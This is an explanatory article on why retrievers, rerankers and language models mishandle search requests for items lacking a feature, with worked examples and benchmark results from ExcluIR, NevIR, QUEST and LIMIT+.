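# Why language models struggle with list and search queries that ask for things lacking a feature

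## What does a request for things that lack a feature require?

A person who searches an online shop for "shirts without stripes" sets two conditions. The results must be shirts, and they must not have stripes. People make similar requests to search engines, recommenders and chatbots, which run on language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text how to produce text). They ask for birds that cannot fly, or for dishes with no nuts. The second condition in such a request is an *absence constraint*, a condition that an item must lack a stated feature. An *exclusion query* is a search request that names something the results must not be or contain. In *ExcluIR* (2024), a collection of such queries for testing and training document search, people "express what they do not want".

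Most people understand these requests easily, but search systems and language models have often handled them badly, sometimes by returning what the user wanted to avoid. Following the shirt request through a typical system makes it easier to see where this can happen.

### From query to answer

A large shop may hold millions of listings, and no program can examine each one closely while the shopper waits. Search systems therefore work in stages. The first stage, the *retriever*, picks candidates from the whole collection by a quick comparison. Some retrievers compare words. BM25, for example, is a long-established formula that scores a document by the query words it contains. Other retrievers compare *embeddings*, which are lists of numbers that represent texts so that similar texts can be found by comparing the numbers. *SetBERT* (2024), a paper on search with logical conditions, adopts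 a common design in which one encoder turns the query into an embedding and another does the same for each document. The system then takes the dot product of the two embeddings by multiplying them number by number and adding up the products.

Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, the first high for clothing and the second high for kitchenware. The query "cotton shirt" might get (0.9, 0.1), a linen shirt (0.8, 0.2) and a kettle (0.1, 0.9). The linen shirt scores 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74 and the kettle 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18, so the shirt ranks higher. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and few of them have a meaning anyone could name.

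The method is fast because most of the work happens in advance. In *CXR-Retrieve*, a test of search in chest X-ray archives, Erez, Kimhi and colleagues (2026) computed the embeddings of all images beforehand, leaving only the query to process at search time. (Text and images can be compared the same way if a model gives both the same form of embedding.) Computing embeddings in advance matters for exclusions because the system fixes each item's embedding before anyone knows which feature a user will want to rule out.

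The *reranker* is a second stage that reads the query together with the candidates and reorders them. It is slower than the first stage, which limits how many candidates it can take. Malaviya, Shaw and colleagues (2023) used a similar second stage in *QUEST*, a set of queries answered from Wikipedia articles. Their classifier judged whether each candidate was relevant, and they gave it only 100 candidates per query. In a shop, the reordered list is the answer. In a chatbot with a search tool, the top candidates go to a language model, which writes the answer from them. A chatbot can also skip the search and write a list from what its model retained in training, in which case any errors don't come from a retriever.

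### The request as a set difference

Let A be the set of all shirts and B the set of all striped things. The shopper wants the *set difference* A \ B, the items in A that are not in B:

A \ B = {x : x ∈ A and x ∉ B}

*Reproducing Complex Set-Compositional Information Retrieval* (Degenhart, Timman and colleagues, 2026) uses this notation for queries such as "Who likes Thin Mints but not the Los Angeles Rams?", where A is the set of people who like Thin Mints and B is the set of people who like the Rams. Longer requests combine more sets. For example, "Orchids of Indonesia and Malaysia but not Thailand", from Malaviya and colleagues, has the form (A ∩ B) \ C, where A ∩ B means the items in both A and B.

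A shop with six items is enough to show how this works.

| Item | Shirt (in A)? | Striped (in B)? | In A \ B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White shirt | yes | no | yes |
| Denim shirt | yes | no | yes |
| Pinstriped shirt | yes | yes | no |
| Hooped rugby shirt | yes | yes | no |
| Striped scarf | no | yes | no |
| Plain hat | no | no | no |

The white and denim shirts are the two correct items. The plain hat also lacks the excluded feature, but it is a wrong answer because the exclusion only removes things from A. *Know-Thy-Not* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a study of image search, similarly sorts a collection into correct, confusing and irrelevant items. In the shop, the pinstriped and rugby shirts are confusing, and the scarf and hat are irrelevant. The confusing items are the hardest to keep out because they fit everything in the query except the "without" condition.

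Two measures of a system's performance are *precision*, the share of returned items that are correct, and *recall*, the share of correct items that the system returns. If the system returns the white shirt, the pinstriped shirt and the rugby shirt, its precision is one third and its recall is one half. If it returns all four shirts, its precision is one half and its recall is perfect, even though it ignored what the user ruled out. If it returns only the white shirt, its precision is perfect and its recall is one half, which is enough for somebody buying one shirt but not for somebody compiling a full list.

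Precision@k and recall@k count only the first k results, but researchers define recall@k in different ways. Erez and colleagues give a query a recall@k of 1 if at least one correct image appears in the first k results. *SetBERT* reports ordinary recall@k, which is the share of correct items found in the first k results, and a stricter measure, MRecall@k, which requires every correct item when there are few of them. If a system's first two results include the white shirt but miss the denim one, its recall@2 is one half by the ordinary definition and 1 by Erez and colleagues' definition, while its MRecall@2 is 0.

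Precision also counts all wrong results equally. Returning the hat lowers it as much as returning the pinstriped shirt, though only the shirt breaks the exclusion. The *violation rate* measures only that kind of error, as the share of queries whose results include an excluded document or item.

### Four requests that look alike

"Flowers besides tulips" excludes a named item. Petcu, Bhargav and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers*, call words such as "besides" and "except" exceptors. They write the result as S \ E, where S is the set of all candidate answers and E is the subset to leave out. Their example is a search for Tom Hanks films besides *Forrest Gump*. To check a result, a system only has to recognise whether it is the excluded item, which it can often do from the title. The check is harder when the excluded name covers a whole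 kind. To answer "shorebirds that are not sandpipers", an example from Malaviya and colleagues, a system must know that a dunlin is a sandpiper, which is not clear from its name.

To answer the query "birds without wings", a system must know whether each candidate bird has wings, so a list of names is not enough. Likewise, a search for films that do not feature Tom Hanks depends on the cast of each film. The exact wording of the feature also matters. "Birds that cannot fly" includes penguins and ostriches, but no living species strictly lacks wings, since even the kiwi has small vestigial ones. The extinct moa of New Zealand would qualify as wingless.

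*Exploring Query Categorisation for Query Expansion* (2015) places "terrorist attacks on the US other than 9/11" in the same category as "restaurants not serving Chinese food", because each query contains a term for something unwanted. This grouping is reasonable if the aim is to stop a search engine from matching the term, but the two queries need different evidence. The first excludes one known event, while the second depends on the menu of every restaurant in town. Petcu and colleagues instead reserve set subtraction for exceptors and treat other negation as an opposition between a statement and its denial. Degenhart and colleagues use set subtraction more broadly, which seems more practical for describing which answers are correct. For example, the films that do not feature Tom Hanks are all films minus those that do.

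Finding a text that makes a negative statement is a different task. For example, a doctor might look for a trial report stating that a drug did not cause drowsiness. Petcu and colleagues test retrievers on this task with pairs of passages, one containing a negation and the other its positive counterpart, and with two queries that differ in the same way. A retriever succeeds only if it ranks the matching passage first for both queries. In the doctor's search, the right document mentions drowsiness and denies it, whereas under an absence constraint the right document may never mention the unwanted feature. A good score on these pairs therefore does not establish that a retriever can find shirts without stripes.

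"States without the letter e" excludes a feature of the name's spelling, not of the place. Ohio qualifies, but Texas contains an e. Because the name contains all the evidence, checking it letter by letter gives a certain answer, which is rarely possible for features like wings or nuts. This check takes extra work for language models because they usually process text in chunks of several letters.

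### Three steps that can fail separately

To answer a request for things that lack a feature, a system must read the exclusion correctly, find candidates, and establish that each one lacks the feature. It can fail at any one of these steps even if it does the others correctly.

For the reading step, Merra, Zaidan and de Sousa Nascimento (2023), in *Improving the Relevance of Product Search for Queries with Negations*, distinguish a negation cue from its scope, the part of the query that the cue affects. In "iPhone 13 cover without ring", the cue is "without" and the scope is "ring". They count a query as negated only if the user wants a product without one or more properties, so "Spiderman No Way Home" does not count, even though it contains "no". A cue can also be part of a word, as in "wireless", but some apparent cues are misleading, such as the "anti" in "anti-theft envelope", which does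 not mean an envelope without theft. A system can also get the scope wrong. If it extends the exclusion in "shirt with no stripes and a button-down collar" to the end of the query, it will exclude the collars that the shopper wants.

The second step is to get correct items into the candidate set. A reranker cannot restore items the retriever misses, and Malaviya and colleagues note that the retriever's recall over its 100 candidates caps the recall of their whole system. Exclusion queries make this step harder because sellers tend to describe a product by what it has. Guo, Al-Darabsah and colleagues (2025) give the example "men sneakers no laces" in *Learning to Rewrite Negation Queries in Product Search*. A slip-on shoe satisfies this query, but its product text may not contain the word "laces", so a retriever that looks for texts resembling the query has little basis for matching the two.

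The third step requires evidence about each candidate. For a positive condition, there is usually a sentence that shows the candidate meets it. Malaviya and colleagues asked annotators to highlight the sentences in each article that showed how an item met the conditions of a query. For negated conditions, the annotators marked sentences that provided counter-evidence. A plot summary can show that a film has aliens, but its writer will seldom mention that a film has none. The lack of a mention may prove nothing if the writer had no reason to bring up aliens.

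In the six-item shop, a system that misreads "without" returns the pinstriped shirt. A second system reads the query correctly, but its retriever fetches only the two striped shirts, so nothing is left after a filter removes them. A third reads the query correctly and finds every shirt, but it also returns the rugby shirt because the listing says "hooped" and never "stripes". The shopper sees a striped shirt in both the first and third cases, so the violation rate alone is not enough to tell which step went wrong.

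### Two rules for missing information

Every system needs a rule, explicit or not, for features that a source does not mention. For example, a menu might list grilled leeks with romesco sauce without mentioning nuts. The *closed-world assumption* treats anything the source does not state as false, so the dish is taken to have no nuts. The *open-world assumption* treats it as unknown, so the diner has to ask. Asking is wise here because cooks usually make romesco with almonds or hazelnuts.

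*Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) sets out the two rules for knowledge bases, or structured stores of facts. The closed-world rule suits a company's own database, because the company knows all its employees and orders. The open-world rule suits general collections that nobody could complete. In the paper's example, the entry for Marie Curie records Polish citizenship. If someone asks whether she was an Australian citizen, the answer is "no" under the closed-world rule and "unknown" under the open-world rule.

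The open-world rule, applied strictly, makes many absence constraints impossible to satisfy. If a user asks for prize winners who are not US citizens, a store that records only positive facts must return an empty list, since any winner's record of US citizenship might be missing. The closed-world rule returns a long list that includes every American winner whose citizenship nobody entered. Razniewski and colleagues describe a middle option, partial closed-world assumptions, which treat some parts of a source as complete and leave others open. For example, a menu with a full allergen list under each dish could count as closed for nuts but open for the origin of the leeks.

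The choice of rule also changes which answers count as correct. Erez and colleagues score queries such as "atelectasis and no pneumonia" (atelectasis is partial collapse of the lung) in two ways. Their main rule accepts an image unless its label confirms pneumonia, and their strict rule accepts it only if the label confirms that pneumonia is absent. Suppose the white shirt's listing in the six-item shop includes the word "plain", while the denim shirt's gives only size and fabric. A system that returns those two shirts has perfect precision under the main rule and a precision of one half under the strict rule.

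## How often do search systems return what the user excluded?

*ExcluIR* provides the most direct count. Each of its 3,452 test queries has one correct document and one that the query excludes. The published scores for nine retrievers, tested in 2024, imply that the excluded document ranked first for 16% to 44% of queries, depending on the retriever and its training data.

The researchers built the test from HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset in which each question draws on two related Wikipedia articles. For each pair of articles, ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) wrote a query relevant to both, then revised it to exclude information from one of them. It relied on a few stock phrases, such as "excluding any information about", so the researchers had it rephrase the queries. Seventeen workers then accepted, rewrote or discarded each query in a sample of 4,000, which left the 3,452 test queries. The other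 70,293 queries, which the workers did not check, became a training set.

One query asks for a Paul Walker film other than the Christmas drama *Noel*. The correct document is Walker's biography, which lists his films, and the excluded document is the article on *Noel*, which names him in the cast. A retriever has to find the biography among 90,406 documents and rank it above the *Noel* article.

The researchers report *Right Rank*, the share of queries for which the correct document ranks above the excluded one. Random ordering would score 50%. They also report the difference between two recalls:

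ΔR@1 = R@1(correct document) − R@1(excluded document)

GTR is an embedding model, and one version of it learned from Natural Questions, a large set of questions that people typed into Google. That version put the correct document first for 59.8% of queries, and its ΔR@1 was 34.9 points. Subtracting the second figure from the first gives a violation rate of 24.9% for the top result. The same subtraction works for the other retrievers:

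| Retriever | How it matches | Correct document first | Excluded document first | Right Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | shared words | 50% | 42% | 53% |
| DPR | one embedding per text | 49% | 32% | 59% |
| GTR | one embedding per text | 60% | 25% | 68% |
| ColBERT | one embedding per token | 57% | 37% | 60% |
| SEAL | generates phrases from the document | 44% | 27% | 60% |
| NCI | generates a document code | 31% | 16% | 57% |

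All of these systems except BM25 were trained on Natural Questions. NCI has the lowest violation rate, but mostly because it finds so little. It puts the correct document first for only 31% of queries, and its Right Rank is not far above chance. A violation rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the system's recall.

Training data made a large difference. When GTR was trained on HotpotQA instead of Natural Questions, it put the excluded document first for 40% of queries, and its Right Rank fell to 57%. The researchers suggest that Natural Questions helped because its queries are more varied and include more exclusions.

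Rerankers did only slightly better than the best retrievers. The researchers used eleven *cross-encoders*, models that read the query and a document together, to reorder BM25's first 100 results. The best, MonoT5-large, reached a Right Rank of 70.9%, compared with 69.0% for all-mpnet-base-v2, a small embedding model that reads the query and document separately.

Adding the 70,293 exclusion queries to the training data helped some designs much more than others. SEAL's Right Rank rose from 60% to 78%, while ColBERT stayed at 60%. On average, the retrievers that generate text gained 17.8 points and those that compare embeddings gained 4.8. The researchers conclude that generative retrievers have a natural advantage with exclusions. Before this training, though, GTR had outperformed every generative retriever. The training queries also came from the same ChatGPT prompts as the test queries, so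 some of the gain may come from familiarity with their style.

Looking only at the first result also understates how often users see what they excluded. Kim, Myung and Han (2026) found in *E-SENS* that four embedding models from OpenAI and the Qwen3 series put the excluded document in the top five for 73% to 89% of these queries.

### Pairs of passages that differ in one negation

An excluded document can rank high because it fits the topic. *NevIR* (Weller, Lawrie and Van Durme, 2023) isolates the effect of negation using 2,556 pairs of passages that are nearly identical except for a negation. The pairs come from CondaQA, a reading test for which people had edited passages to undo a negation or change what it applied to. Crowd workers wrote two queries for each pair, each answerable from only one of the passages. They could not use any word that appeared in just one passage, so a system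 cannot succeed by matching words.

One pair of passages is about nickel coins. Both say that cheaper iron alloys replaced nickel in the late 20th century, but one includes the phrase "except in the United States and Canada" and the other "throughout the United States, Canada, and elsewhere in the Americas". The query "What countries did not replace nickel with iron alloys in the 20th century?" fits the first passage, and "What countries replaced nickel with iron alloys in the 20th century?" fits the second.

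Suppose a retriever takes no account of "not". The two queries then look the same to it, so each passage gets the same score both times:

| Query | Score of "except" passage | Score of "throughout" passage | Ranked first | Right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| did not replace | 0.82 | 0.80 | "except" | yes |
| replaced | 0.82 | 0.80 | "except" | no |

This retriever is right half the time when each query is judged separately. Weller and colleagues instead used *pairwise accuracy*, which counts a pair as correct only if the system gets both queries right. By that measure, the retriever scores zero on this pair and would score zero on every other pair. A system that ranked at random would get each query right with probability 1/2, and both with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 25%.

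A score below 25% is therefore a sign that a system tends to keep the same order whichever query it receives. A score near 25% can hide the same habit. Vexler, Idan and colleagues (2026), in *NSFL*, report that BGE-Large-v1.5, an embedding model from 2023, got 61.14% of single queries right and 25.60% of pairs. Let b be the share of pairs with both queries right and n the share with neither right. Every other pair has exactly one right, so:

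single-query accuracy = b + (1 − b − n)/2

n = 1 + b − 2 × (single-query accuracy) = 1 + 0.2560 − 1.2228 ≈ 0.03

The model ranked the same passage first for both queries in about 71% of pairs. It changed the order in the other 29%, and was right in nearly nine out of ten of those. It seldom reversed the meaning of a negation, but the negation usually had too little effect to change the ranking.

### Scores by type of system

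Most of the systems that Weller and colleagues tested in 2023 scored below 25%. In *Reproducing NevIR*, van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025) reran nearly all of those systems, got almost the same scores, and added newer models. One type new to the test was a general language model that receives the query and a list of passages and writes out a better order.

| Type of system | Pairwise accuracy in the 2023 study | Best newer model in the 2025 study |
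|---|---|---|
| Sparse (weights for words) | 2.0% to 8.7% | SPLADE-v3, 9.9% |
| Single-vector (one embedding per text) | 6.8% to 11.1% | GritLM-7B, 39.0% |
| Late interaction (one embedding per token) | 13.0% to 19.7% | none added |
| Cross-encoder (reads query and passage together) | 22.4% to 50.6% | jina-reranker-v2-base-multilingual, 65.2% |
| Language model reordering a list | not tested | o3-mini, 77.3% |

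TF-IDF, a classic formula for matching words, has the lowest score, 2.0%, because the queries were not allowed to use distinctive words. Among the other systems, those that read the query and the passage together do better than those that process them separately, but the ones that read both together are too slow for anything except reranking.

Model size alone does not explain the differences. RepLlama, a single-vector model, and GritLM both have 7 billion parameters, but RepLlama scored 13.0% and GritLM scored 39.0%. GritLM was also trained to generate text, which may have helped, though van den Elsen and colleagues did not test this. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large scored 22.6%, slightly below random ranking. The best cross-encoder had only 278 million parameters.

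When language models reordered a list, larger models generally did better. Qwen2-1.5B scored 11.4%, Mistral-7B 46.3%, GPT-4o-mini 64.1% and GPT-4o 70.1%. The researchers put this type of system's gain over earlier approaches at 20%, which is close to the 19.5-point gap between GPT-4o and MonoT5-3B, the best model in the 2023 study. Compared with the best newer cross-encoder, o3-mini's lead is 12 points. Showing the models five solved examples raised GPT-4o's score to 76.9% but lowered Mistral-7B's to 39.0%.

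Reasoning before answering also seems to help. *Rank1* (2025) introduced rerankers that write out their reasoning about each passage before judging it. The version with 7 billion parameters scored 65.1%, compared with 31.6% for RankLlama, a reranker of the same size that scores passages without writing out any reasoning. The 32-billion version scored 70.1%, the same as GPT-4o.

### How far from human performance?

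Weller and colleagues report human accuracy of 100%, 23 points above o3-mini's. This figure comes from three people who each ranked the same ten test examples correctly. Ten examples are too few to rule out a fair number of unclear pairs in the full set. The strongest models made some of their errors on distinctions that a person might also miss. For example, GPT-4o and o3-mini both failed a query about whether an event was officially organised, where the passages differed only in whether the exhibitions were "formal" or "informal".

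Bian, Xu and colleagues (2026) later found more ambiguity when they had people review 76 NevIR validation queries for *Preference Is Not Position*. The reviewers saw no difference between the two passages for 19 queries and could not settle another four. Of the 52 clear preferences that the researchers could compare with the official labels, five disagreed. The sample is small, and the researchers did not change the official labels, but the results suggest that careful readers would score below 100% on the full test. The real gap between people and the best models may therefore be smaller than the published one.

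### Newer retrievers and rerankers

Bian and colleagues also tested a complete search pipeline. They combined results from an embedding model, a sparse model and BM25, then used a reranker to reorder the top 20. The combined first stage got 10.8% of pairs right. The figure rose to 43.4% with bge-reranker-v2-m3, a cross-encoder from 2024, and to 59.0% with Qwen3-14B-AWQ, a compressed version of an open-weight language model from 2025. Bian and colleagues warn against comparing these figures directly with earlier NevIR scores, because they counted only pairs with both passages among the candidates and used the first-stage ranking to break ties.

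Most of the remaining errors came from ties. Qwen3 graded each passage separately from 0 to 4. For 27% of queries, it gave both passages the same grade, usually the highest, which it was told to give only to passages that explicitly met every condition. These pairs kept their order from the first stage, which was right about half the time. When Qwen3 gave the two passages different grades, it ranked the right one higher 92% of the time.

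Their results also show a weakness in pairwise accuracy. One ranker, which they trained only on the passage pairs, got 21.2% of pairs right, about twice the first stage's score. But it also moved the correct passage from an average position of 4 to 92, too far down for a user to scroll. Pairwise accuracy doesn't measure this drop because it counts a pair as correct whenever the other passage ranks lower.

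*Coverage Under Contradiction* (2026) examines search in collections where many passages deny a fact. The researchers used the language model Llama-3.3-70B to rewrite documents so that some of their facts became negative. They added these documents to six existing test collections and included the negated facts among those to be found. The share of relevant facts covered by the top 20 results fell on every collection, by 7 to 25 points for the embedding model Qwen3-Embedding-8B, by 7 to 27 points for the embedding model jina-embeddings-v5-text-small and by 5 to 23 points for BM25, an older word-matching formula. Part of the drop may reflect the larger number of facts competing for the same 20 places. The two embedding models did no better than BM25.

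These scores do not cover the strongest models of late 2026. Bian and colleagues ran a pilot with GPT-6 but used open-weight rerankers for their main comparison. The best NevIR score above is from o3-mini, which OpenAI released in January 2025, and newer models may do considerably better. The results for retrievers are more likely to remain relevant, because a service with millions of documents still needs a fast first stage.

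### Why progress on one test may not carry over

NevIR and ExcluIR both involve negation, but they test different skills. In the nickel pair, the passage that fits the negated query also contains a negation ("except"), so a system can succeed by matching the two. In the Paul Walker query, neither document has a relevant negation. The system has to rank *Noel* lower because the query names it, which is the reverse of what retrievers normally do with a name in a query. Their scales also differ, since random ranking scores 25% on NevIR and 50% on ExcluIR's Right Rank.

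Van den Elsen and colleagues tested whether training on NevIR helps with ExcluIR, and vice versa. They used four models of different types: multi-qa-mpnet-base-dot-v1 (single-vector), ColBERTv1 (late interaction), MonoT5-base (cross-encoder) and Mistral-7B (a language model reordering a list). Training on NevIR raised NevIR scores to about 50% for multi-qa-mpnet-base-dot-v1 and ColBERTv1, and to about 75% for MonoT5-base and Mistral-7B. Training on one dataset improved scores on the other only for MonoT5-base, and this held in both directions. Training on both datasets together brought every model to its best score, or close to it, on both tests.

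They attribute this transfer partly to the cross-encoder's large size. Size cannot be the main reason, because MonoT5-base has 223 million parameters and Mistral-7B has about thirty times as many. Their other explanation, that a cross-encoder combines query and document in one richer representation, is more plausible, but Mistral-7B also processes the query and passages together. The experiment tested only one model of each type, so it cannot show whether cross-encoders in general transfer what they learn or whether MonoT5-base is a special case.

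Training on negation can also make ordinary search worse. The researchers tested this on MS MARCO, a standard test built from real search queries. They measured mean reciprocal rank, the average of scores that are 1 when a query's first correct result is at the top, 1/2 when it is second, and so on, with 0 for anything below tenth place. The version of multi-qa-mpnet that did best on NevIR scored only 0.06 on MS MARCO. Choosing a version that balanced the two tests raised that score to 0.20 and lowered the NevIR score only from 50.1% to 48.9%. The same approach raised MonoT5-base's MS MARCO score from 0.16 to 0.30 without lowering its NevIR score. Mistral-7B's MS MARCO score stayed steady throughout its training.

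Training on logical queries does not guarantee a better NevIR score either. Vexler and colleagues tested LogiCoL-E5-v2, an embedding model trained on queries with conditions such as "and", "or" and "not". It got 11.7% of NevIR pairs right, while E5-base-v2, which lacks that training, got 19.1%.

### Kinds of negation that the tests leave out

Petcu and colleagues offer one reason why skills transfer so poorly: each test covers only a few of the ways in which English expresses a negative. Their taxonomy first separates negation that a writer adds to a word or clause from negation that is already part of a word's meaning. The added kind includes:

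- sentential negation, with "no", "not" or "none"
- exceptors, as in "flowers besides tulips"
- quantifiers that conflict, as when a query asks about all films and a passage describes some that do not qualify
- affixal negation, as in "unhappy" or "careless"

Negation within a word's meaning is either implicit, as in "lack" and "refuse", or contrasting, as in "fast" and "slow".

The researchers then used GPT-4o-mini to sort the examples in existing tests. Of NevIR's 225 validation pairs, it classed 79 as sentential, 54 as affixal and 44 as implicit. It found no negation in 31, and the remaining 17 were spread over all the other types. In ExcluIR, it classed 82% of the queries as exclusions and another 9% as sentential or implicit. When the researchers inspected that 9%, they found exclusions worded differently, such as a request for one founder's role in a gymnastics academy "while avoiding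 any mention" of the other's. The sorting method was about 87% accurate on its developers' own data, so the counts are approximate, but the imbalance is too large for this to matter much. NevIR has almost no exclusions, ExcluIR has little else, and conflicting quantifiers and opposites are rare in both.

Petcu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to generate two datasets from Wikipedia pages on 100 topics. Each example has two queries and two passages, as in NevIR. In the first dataset (1,505 examples), the model wrote the positive passage freely as an answer to the positive query. In the second (1,479 examples), it made the positive passage by removing the negation from the negative one, so the two passages share more wording.

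Exceptors were significantly harder than every other type for the 20 systems tested on the first dataset. People who took the same test got only about 66% of pairs right, and annotators checking the examples disagreed most about exceptors. Some of the difficulty with exceptors, and some of the systems' apparent mistakes on these datasets, may therefore come from errors in the examples.

Training on the generated examples raised scores faster at first than training on NevIR's own training set, but led to a lower final score. The model multi-qa-mpnet scored 34% on NevIR after one pass through the first generated dataset, compared with 12% after one pass through NevIR's training set. After twenty passes, it scored 40% with the generated data and 52% with NevIR's.

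*Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (Tan and Blanco, 2026) provides separate evidence that the type of negation in training matters. Much of the earlier work had concentrated on "not", "n't" and "never". Tan and Blanco gave BERT-large, a language model from 2018, extra training in predicting whether the next sentence would contain a negation. Its accuracy on CondaQA rose from 46.8% to 50.1% when the negations in that training were affixal (formed with a prefix or suffix, such as "un-" or "-less"), but only to 48.3% when they were single words such as "not". Tan and Blanco also tested models on NevIR, but they turned it into a choice between two passages and scored each query separately, so their results would look misleadingly high beside the pairwise accuracies above.

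Classifying queries by their wording does not show what a system must know to answer them. "Shirts with no sleeves" (sentential), "sleeveless shirts" (affixal) and "shirts that lack sleeves" (implicit) all express the same absence constraint. Neither NevIR nor ExcluIR covers the common case where a product page never mentions sleeves. Both also mark only one document as correct for each query, but a shopper or researcher may want every item that qualifies.

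### Whether people avoid negated queries

Search logs are a poor guide to how often people want to exclude something. Weller and colleagues say, without survey data, that most users avoid negated queries in search engines such as Google. People may have tried them, gotten poor results and stopped. Website owners may also adapt. Google once took a University of Utah list of things not to do during a seizure and presented it as a list of things to do. The university has since rewritten the page without negations.

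Users' avoidance of negated queries can become self-reinforcing. Developers train retrievers largely on past searches, and the standard training sets contain few negated queries. These retrievers then handle negation badly, which gives users another reason to avoid it. Weller and colleagues leave open whether negated queries are rare because few people need them or because people have learned from using search engines to avoid them.

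## What happens when the answer is a complete set of items?

When a query calls for a complete set, such as a species checklist or a filmography, even good retrievers leave out more than half of the correct items. The main evidence comes from *QUEST*, the 2023 collection of Wikipedia queries that includes the orchid and shorebird examples above.

Malaviya and colleagues built its 3,357 queries from the categories that Wikipedia editors assign to articles. They chose categories of films, books, plants and animals, collected the articles in each, and combined up to three categories using seven templates. One template is a single category, and four join two or three categories with "and" or "or". The other two exclude a category: A \ B, as in "Indian sport films that are not about cricket", and (A ∩ B) \ C, as in the orchid query. Crowd workers then reworded each combination as a natural request.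 The researchers removed the category labels from all 325,505 articles, so a system has to judge each item from its text.

Each query must have between 2 and 20 correct items, and in the A \ B template, A must have more than 50 but fewer than 200 members, so the exclusion always removes most of A. If A has 51 members and at most 20 are correct, B must remove at least 31. A system that found all of A but ignored the exclusion would therefore have a precision below 40%.

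The answer lists in *QUEST* contain errors because Wikipedia's categories are incomplete. Workers checked each listed answer against its article for films and books, but not for plants and animals, which required too much specialist knowledge. The unchecked lists rely on the closed-world assumption, so a tree counts as absent from Canada if nobody has put it in the category for Canadian trees. A correct item can also be missing from the category a query asks for, and a system then loses marks for returning it. The researchers examined a sample of their best system's supposedly wrong items and judged 28.8% to be relevant, so the reported precision figures are somewhat too low.

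### Why a full list is harder than one good result

Suppose a query has ten correct items and a retriever has an 80% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. It will almost certainly find at least one, but its chance of finding all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

The best retriever Malaviya and colleagues tested in 2023 was a T5-Large embedding model trained on *QUEST*'s training queries. Its recall@100 was 0.476, but it found every correct item for only 14% of queries. With 1,000 results instead of 100, those figures rose to 0.757 and 41%. BM25 had a recall@100 of 0.197 and found the full set for fewer than 4% of queries.

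A search engine can show ten results and let the user decide when to stop, but a system that returns a complete set must accept or reject each candidate. Malaviya and colleagues' classifier averaged 0.368 in recall and 0.165 in precision, so roughly five in six of the items it accepted were wrong according to the answer lists.

They combined precision (P) and recall (R) into one score for each query, F1 = 2PR / (P + R), which is high only if both are high. The average was 0.192 overall and varied a lot by template:

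| Template | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| A | 0.274 |
| A ∪ B (in A or B) | 0.282 |
| A \ B | 0.193 |
| (A ∩ B) \ C | 0.122 |
| A ∩ B | 0.092 |
| A ∩ B ∩ C | 0.086 |

Exclusion queries were harder than single-category queries, but "and" queries were harder still. The researchers caution against drawing strong conclusions from these differences, because the templates also differ in their categories and in how many items are correct.

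They also checked which conditions the wrong items failed to meet. For A \ B queries, the item had the excluded feature in 59% of the retriever's sampled errors and 38% of the classifier's. For (A ∩ B) \ C queries, the shares were 26% and 68%. Many wrong items on exclusion queries therefore lack the excluded feature but fail another condition. For the orchid query, a system may return an orchid that does not grow in Malaysia.

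### The same categories with a different connective

Few of the original queries differ only in their connective, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of "not". Shen, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *LogiCoL* that only 4% share a component with another query. They therefore built QUEST+Variants, which includes groups of related queries, such as one for films set in both Libya and Tunisia and one for films set in Libya but not in Tunisia. They computed the answers from the category lists and used a language model to make the wording more natural. The test set has 11,854 queries, of which 39% contain an exclusion.

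After ordinary training on *QUEST*, the first 100 results from E5-base-v2, a small embedding model, contained 27% of the correct items for single categories, 23% for "and" queries, 19% for exclusions and 14% for "or" queries. The figure for "or" is probably low because the answer sets are large. In *QUEST*'s "and" queries, each category has more than 50 members and the two share at most 20. Changing "and" to "or" therefore gives at least 51 + 51 − 20 = 82 correct items, and often more than 100. When there are more than 100, even a perfect retriever cannot reach a Recall@100 of 1.

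### Invented people with listed likes

A retriever may score high on *QUEST* without applying every condition. A model that has learned a lot about orchids may place the right species near the query because of general associations. In a 2026 study, Degenhart and colleagues tested retrievers on *QUEST* and then on LIMIT+, a new collection where such associations help little.

LIMIT+ extends LIMIT, a collection of 50,000 invented people, each with a list of things they like, that was built to test a theoretical limit on embeddings. There are 1,848 possible likes, and LIMIT's own queries have a single condition, such as who likes Thin Mints. Degenhart and colleagues combined likes into 700 queries, 100 for each of *QUEST*'s seven templates. Because the lists are complete, the researchers could safely assume that a person doesn't like anything missing from their list, and so compute the correct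 answers exactly. This closed-world assumption is seldom safe for real people or products.

The table shows recall@100 for ten of the systems:

| Retriever | How it matches | QUEST | QUEST+Variants | LIMIT (one condition) | LIMIT+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | shared words | 0.197 | 0.093 | 0.964 | 0.837 |
| Search-R1 | a language model rewrites queries for BM25 | 0.228 | 0.110 | 0.960 | 0.829 |
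| GTE-ModernColBERT | one embedding per token | 0.294 | 0.150 | 0.930 | 0.733 |
| SPLADE-v3 | learned weights for words | 0.393 | 0.186 | 0.810 | 0.614 |
| Set-Comp LSR | adds and subtracts SPLADE's weights | 0.289 | 0.180 | 0.810 | 0.368 |
| ReasonIR-8B | one embedding per text | 0.364 | 0.192 | 0.089 | 0.130 |
| GritLM-7B | one embedding per text | 0.419 | 0.211 | 0.097 | 0.094 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | one embedding per text | 0.384 | 0.196 | 0.051 | 0.045 |
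| E5-base-v2 | one embedding per text | 0.318 | 0.158 | 0.038 | 0.032 |
| LogiCoL | E5-base-v2 with extra training on logical queries | 0.419 | 0.217 | 0.015 | 0.017 |

On *QUEST*, GritLM-7B and LogiCoL found about 42% of the correct items, more than twice BM25's share. The T5-Large retriever from 2023 has a higher published figure, 47.6%, but Degenhart and colleagues did not rerun it. They write that every neural method beat BM25, but two embedding models left out of the table above, Contriever (14.6%) and Promptriever (9.2%), did worse than BM25.

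The order nearly reverses on LIMIT+. BM25 has the highest recall, 0.837 in the paper's results, and no system that uses one embedding per text exceeds 0.13. The paper's abstract gives BM25's recall on LIMIT+ as about 0.96, but that figure is for LIMIT's one-condition queries.

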